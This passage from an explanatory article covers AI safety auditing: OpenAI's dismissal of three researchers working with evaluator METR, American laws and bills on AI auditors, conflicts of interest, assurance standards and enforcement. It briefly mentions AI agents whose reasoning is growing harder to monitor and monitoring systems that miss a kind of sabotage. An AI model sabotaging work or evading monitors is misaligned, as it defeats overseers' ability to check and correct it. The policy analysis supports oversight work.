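The researchers reject this account. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. He said that talking to METR was his job, and that he believed he was really fired for warning that people were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and denied sharing any of its intellectual property. Wang warned that employees who raised concerns or worked closely with outsiders could be fired next. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the three urged OpenAI in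 a joint letter to keep its promise to admit outside monitors.

Nobody outside OpenAI has enough evidence to settle who is right. Korbak and Balesni both feared that the company would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull away from METR. So far it has not, and METR is one of the four organisations it chose in November. The effect on employees could still be serious. METR's reviewers spoke to nine OpenAI researchers at some length, partly to find out how OpenAI had selected the transcripts. If staff are afraid of saying too much, even an embedded evaluator may not learn which data to ask for. A written rule about what employees may tell evaluators would help the company protect its secrets and let employees know when they can safely talk.

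### What the law requires

OpenAI gave METR access voluntarily. Goyal and colleagues point out that the attack did not trigger a mandatory report under SB 53, California's 2025 law on advanced AI. The law requires reports only of narrowly defined incidents, such as death, injury or catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation.

Several American measures would give auditors a larger role. This was their status in late November 2026:

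| Measure | Status | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| California AB 1405 | Law; registration begins 1 January 2029 | Auditors who check AI systems for compliance with state law must register and meet independence rules |
| California SB 813 | Law | Creates a voluntary class of state-approved auditors, called independent verification organisations |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law; audits begin 1 January 2028 | AI developers with revenue above $500 million must commission compliance audits and publish summaries |
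| Federal FRONTIER Act | Bill, introduced in July 2026 | Would place outside evaluators in leading AI companies |
| California expert report | Recommendations, released 18 November 2026 | Proposes compulsory independent testing and state power to shut down dangerous models |

The two California laws regulate auditors but do not oblige anyone to hire one. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, AB 1405 forbids auditors to evaluate their own earlier work or to assign anyone who, within the past twelve months, was responsible for the subject of the audit at the same company. Governor Gavin Newsom signed both laws on 9 September. Nine days later he issued an order that brought some of their deadlines forward by about a year and asked experts how to strengthen the state's laws. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight,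 Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) lists the ideas he wanted them to consider, including compulsory evaluators inside companies and a duty to report incidents like the Hugging Face attack.

Illinois requires an annual audit of whether AI developers follow their own safety frameworks, according to an Axios article reprinted as Ya Libnan's *Newsom’s big AI swings put 2028 in focus* (2026). MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) gives the revenue threshold and the starting date. The audit doesn't assess whether a framework is adequate, so a company with a weak one could pass every year. Engineers call this verification without validation. A bill in the Massachusetts Senate would instead require independent tests of the models every four months. Anthropic has supported the bill, and OpenAI has supported a narrower version.

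California's experts want the state to set the minimum standard. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) names the four as Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. They recommend independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that they would also shorten the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours and extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees. None of these recommendations is law, and California's legislators could not propose new bills until 7 December.

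### Auditors who want to be invited back

Refusing fees, as METR does, removes only part of an evaluator's conflict of interest, because evaluators still need the companies' cooperation. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that evaluators are under "soft pressure" to keep companies willing to work with them. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the legislator behind AB 1405, has heard from evaluators who are careful about what they say so that a company will let them back in.

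In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares AI audits to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could shop around for the rating they wanted. She favours paying auditors from a pool funded by companies and governments. This would stop a company from withholding a fee from an auditor it disliked, but the company could still choose a friendlier one. California's experts suggest that state officials might assign auditors to companies, which would remove that choice. They also want the state to license auditors and revoke the licences of those who lose their independence.

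Working with several companies at once may also help, because an auditor can more easily risk offending one company when it has others to review. Four companies took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), and METR said it had more direct access to private information and more editorial independence than in earlier outside evaluations.

Rules for auditors can also protect the established companies they audit from competitors. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) mentions a paper from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, that warns of such "regulatory moats". A revenue threshold like the one in Illinois partly addresses this concern, because it spares small developers the cost of an audit. The paper also notes that industry proposals concentrate on catastrophic risk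 and may miss harms to civil rights, such as the unfair decisions that ProPublica and Obermeyer and colleagues investigated. California's experts also limited themselves to catastrophic risk, but argued that a system of qualified auditors would make it easier to test for other harms later.

### What an auditor signs

When an American public company publishes its annual accounts, an outside accounting firm signs an opinion on them. In a clean opinion, the firm states that the accounts present the company's finances fairly, in all material respects, under a stated set of accounting rules. The firm claims reasonable assurance, not certainty, and does not vouch for the company as an investment. The company's managers remain responsible for the accounts. But if the company sells shares using audited accounts that contain a serious error, buyers can also sue the accounting firm, which must then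 show that it investigated with reasonable care. In other situations, investors usually have to prove more, such as fraud.

METR signed nothing comparable, but gave what it called preliminary answers to seven questions and listed what it could not rule out. This was honest, because there was no agreed standard that OpenAI could pass or fail. AVERI, an auditing institute that Miles Brundage founded after leaving OpenAI, has proposed four levels of assurance for AI audits, which might eventually let an auditor state how confident readers should be. More than 200 researchers and evaluators have signed a letter calling for standards that would give evaluators full editorial control and the same access as a company's own safety staff.

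According to Mondaq, one of California's new laws means that an audit can help reduce a company's legal liability for harm caused by its AI. A company therefore benefits from a favourable audit even if the auditor was careless. Accounting firms have a reason to be careful because investors can sue them. Lawmakers who let AI companies benefit from audits should make sure that AI auditors also have a reason to be careful.

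### When the auditor finds a fault

An auditor with good access and no conflict of interest may still be unable to make a company change anything. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who used to lead work on responsible AI at Meta, argues that outside testing cannot change companies' behaviour unless other tools back it up. Under New York's law on hiring tools, an employer can publish a bad audit result and keep using the tool. If METR had been allowed to examine OpenAI's remedies and had found them inadequate, it could have reported this but not forced OpenAI to improve them.

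Some people worry that audits would get worse if the law required them. Matt O'Shaughnessy, who also works at the Center for Democracy & Technology, warns that organisations tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only to satisfy the law, and that assessors may then find it harder to win support for deeper changes. Bauer-Kahan argues instead that strong legal requirements can prevent companies from testing their models just for show. Both could be right about different laws, because a duty to correct faults within a fixed time is much harder to treat as a formality than a duty to publish a summary.

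California's experts would let the state order an emergency shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system. Officials would presumably use that power very rarely, so it would do little about ordinary faults, such as a monitoring system that misses one kind of sabotage. The threat of losing in court may matter more for those faults. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. A court can order a company to hand over documents that METR could only ask for.
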